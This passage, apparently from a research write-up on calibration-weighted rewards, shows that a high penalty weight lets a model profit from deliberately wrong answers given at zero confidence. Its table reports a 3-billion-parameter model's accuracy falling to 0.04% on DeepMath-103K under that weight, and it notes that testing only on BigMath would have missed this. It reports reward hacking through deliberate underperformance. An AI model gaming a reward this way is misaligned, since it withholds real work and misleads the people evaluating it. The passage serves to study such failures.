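The weight w sets the size of the penalty for misplaced confidence. When w is 2, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence earns −0.12 points on average. It can earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated. When w is 1, the honest attempt earns 0.09 points on average, more than the wrong answer does. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model answered hard questions correctly after training.

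| Weight w | Questions with some sources missing | Mathematics, DeepMath-103K | Mathematics, BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (paid only for correct answers) | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| 1 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.04% | 31.9% |

With a weight of 2, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics questions but barely changed on the other, BigMath. A reward that can be gamed is therefore not always gamed, and a designer who had tested only on BigMath would have missed the problem.
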